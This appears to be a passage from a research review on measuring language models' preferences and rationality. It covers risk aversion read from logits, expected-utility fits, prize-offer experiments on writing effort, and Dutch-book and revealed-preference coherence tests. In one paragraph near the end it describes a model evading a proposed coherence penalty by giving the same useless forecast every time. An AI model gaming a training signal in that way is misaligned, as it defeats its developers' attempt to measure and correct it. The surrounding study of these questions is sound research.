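### Risk aversion and sensitivity to expected utility

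In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tried to measure how strongly models prefer one option to another inside the network. Before producing a token, a language model gives each possible token a score called a logit. The token's probability is proportional to e^(logit/temperature), where temperature is a setting that controls randomness. If a model must answer "A" or "B" in a single token at a temperature of 1, the gap between the two logits works like a difference between Bradley-Terry scores. Buchanan and Foster read this gap directly in open models and estimated it from repeated choices in proprietary ones.

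In one experiment, twelve models chose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation. A typical choice would be between a 5 per cent return with a standard deviation of 10 per cent and a 12 per cent return with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The models rejected investments that had both a lower expected return and a higher standard deviation, and ranked the rest consistently. All twelve were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so customers who delegated the same decision to different developers' models would end up with different portfolios.

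The strength of these preferences was less stable than their order. Moving an option to another place in the menu could change its apparent value, and adding a third, clearly worse investment could change the strength of preference between the original two. The second effect violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition about adding options to a menu. This condition differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries. Buchanan and Foster didn't test that axiom, and a mean and standard deviation don't fully specify a lottery.

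Qwen's near-neutrality towards risk is compatible with these results, because Qwen reasoned before choosing, Buchanan and Foster's models had to answer in one token, and the tasks were different. Measured risk aversion may therefore depend on how the model is allowed to answer. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to several chosen levels of risk aversion and matched them closely, so a developer can change the default.

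Helzner measures how reliably an agent's choices follow subjective expected utility (EU). In his model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(α × EU). An agent with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high α almost always chooses the option with the highest EU.

He tried this on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using insurance claims and bets on urns, and varied the temperature. Temperature had a structured effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. The choices revealed little about the models' beliefs and utilities, because a higher probability for an outcome can make up for a lower utility. A high α would therefore mean that some beliefs and utilities fit the choices well, but it would give little indication of which ones. The formula also assumes that the agent has a single probability for each event, so it can't detect ambiguity aversion.

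### Whether fitted utilities affect behaviour

If a fitted utility describes a goal, it should influence what a model does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They fitted a separate utility function for each model in each of four areas. One area covered policies, and the other three covered numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The 28 functions predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average and 88.9% at worst. Some of this accuracy may be easy to achieve, since a model that always preferred saving more lives would be fairly predictable in the last three areas.

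The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each task, a model wrote one entry for an outcome near the top of its own ranking and another for an outcome near the bottom. Three language models judged which entry was better without seeing the promised outcome. Zhou and Ackerman ran 8,400 such comparisons, then changed other parts of the prompt to check that prompt changes could affect the quality of the writing at all.

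| Entry whose wins they counted | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome as the prize | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added plea for a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome as the prize | No stated prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering a model a prize it preferred made no clear difference to its writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. A plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of them, so the models usually had room to improve. An expected utility maximiser that cared about the prizes and believed the offer would try harder for a prize it preferred, because better writing raises its chance of winning.

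The preferences may still influence behaviour. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and their training may have taught them to do equally good work whatever the consequences. They wrote worse essays when the prize would support a harmful cause, which suggests that a stated consequence can matter, though Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to refuse. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Fitted utilities may therefore predict further choices and recommendations better than they predict effort. Naming a painting to rescue is also more like answering the original questionnaire than writing a good essay is.

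### Exact tests on a finite set of answers

Savage's theorem assumes that an agent has preferences among infinitely many options, but an experimenter sees only finitely many choices. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, therefore recommends theorems from revealed-preference theory, which economists use to infer preferences from purchases and other choices. These theorems give conditions that a finite set of choices satisfies if and only if some utility function or probability distribution fits it. If the choices meet the conditions, no further test of the same choices can show them to be irrational in the relevant sense.

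A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat applies this idea to shopping. Suppose a model has 10 euros. When apples cost 1 euro and pears 2, it buys 2 apples and 4 pears. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 apples and 2 pears. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8 euros, so no utility function that increases with the amount of fruit fits both purchases. A common measure of consistency is how far every budget must shrink before the contradiction disappears. Here that happens at 80 per cent of the original budget, so the score is 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged over 0.997 in a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, higher than people in similar experiments, although the tasks involved only two goods and relatively few budgets.

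For probabilities, Andrews uses a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. A model states probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n events, and an imaginary bettor treats them as prices. The bettor stakes bᵢ on each event, where a negative stake is a bet against it. A linear program finds the stakes that guarantee the largest profit:

L = the maximum, over all stakes whose sizes add up to at most 1, of the minimum, over all possible results, of the sum of bᵢ × (xᵢ − pᵢ)

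Here xᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 otherwise. By de Finetti's theorem, L is 0 exactly when some probability distribution fits all the stated probabilities. If L is above 0, the bettor has a Dutch book.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example about a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. A model put the probability of a return from −1 to 0 at 0.4000, from 0 to 1 at 0.3833, and from −1 to 1 at 0.8167. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is only 0.7833. At prices set by these probabilities, a bettor buys a bet on each narrow range and sells one on the wide range, with each bet paying a third of a unit if it wins. If the return lands in the wide range, the bettor collects a third on one bet and owes a third on another. Otherwise, no payment is due. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference in price, (0.8167 −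 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011. The smallest correction that makes the three probabilities consistent also changes each by about 0.011, raising the two lower ones and lowering the highest.

They measured L for 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date, asking about 14 events in separate sessions. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately, although accuracy varied much less than coherence. Events that linked two stocks or several days made the forecasts less coherent.

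GPT-OSS-120B answered 95 per cent of questions the same way all five times, so averaging its answers helped little. Its incoherence was mostly systematic, unlike the random variation that Thurstone's model describes. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared.

Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed that one can build Dutch books from language models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences, and that they discussed correcting the models' outputs afterwards. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test, since a bettor can multiply any sure profit by raising the stakes. Andrews limits the total stakes, which makes it possible to compare how incoherent different models' probabilities are.

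*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word can be exploited in both ways. Even if perfect coherence is impossible, the avoidable loss may be very small, as it was when GPT-OSS-120B answered the 14 questions together.

Andrews proposes using L as a penalty in training. A developer would generate related questions, compute L from the model's answers, and adjust the model to reduce it, without waiting to learn which events happened. A model could avoid the penalty by giving the same coherent but useless forecast every time, so the developer would still need to reward accuracy. Andrews doesn't train a model this way, but he cites work in which training on how forecasts turned out reduced sure-profit violations, even though the training didn't target them.

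A model can have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences yet fail to combine them when it chooses. A 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives an exact test for this, based on how an agent divides money among possible events. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied the test to language models.

### Order, wording, persona and forced choice

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often picked "A" whichever outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues count such answers as a 50-50 split and interpret them as indifference, because the fitted utilities then predicted held-out choices more accurately. But a model that can answer only "A" or "B" can't report that it has no judgement. Mazeika and colleagues also treat decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences, although an agent that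 is indifferent between all outcomes has complete preferences too. The small-improvement test could help distinguish indifference from a lack of judgement, and ladders like those of Ajayi and colleagues could supply the improved outcomes.

Sensitivity to wording depends on what researchers measure. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings and labels, and long stretches of unrelated programming text. A strong correlation means that the overall ranking stayed similar, but options with similar utilities could still have switched places. Small shifts matter more for probabilities, which have to add up exactly. Andrews and Sarkar found that most of the irrelevant notes they added to a prompt, including one about the user's morning coffee, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Some increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Andrews recommends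 describing the same problem in several ways and counting any conflict between the answers as a violation.

Giving a model a persona can completely replace its preference ranking. Mazeika and colleagues had a model imitate American politicians and fitted utilities to each imitation. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One model can therefore produce several very different sets of preferences, and utilities that fit well may describe the persona in the prompt. Andrews suggests testing consistency within one role at a time. That is a fair test if the utilities are used for forecasting, but it doesn't show how an agent will behave when its role changes during a task.

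Even a ranking that stays the same under all these changes may not be a goal. People's writing contains fairly consistent judgements about which outcomes are better, and a model could learn to reproduce them without trying to bring anything about. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had utilities more similar to each other, and suggest that overlapping training data may be the reason. They also found that simple formulas could predict the fitted utilities from the network's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This is evidence that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to choose actions.

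### Consistent preferences for bad outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted utilities that rise with the logarithm of the number of lives, so this rate means the difference in utility between the two nationalities was as large as the difference between saving one person and saving ten of the same nationality. The calculation is only as reliable as the forced choices and the fitted curve. The axioms allow this exchange rate, just as they allowed the saboteur's robot to prefer damaged parcels.

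Andrews likewise notes that a model can avoid his penalties even with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function. If a model pursued harmful outcomes, removing its inconsistencies might make it better at achieving them.

Changing what a model prefers requires a different kind of training. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, using a language model to play people with profiles from US census data, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the assembly's votes. The model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. The researchers still had to decide whose votes the model should match, which they could not have done with a consistency test.
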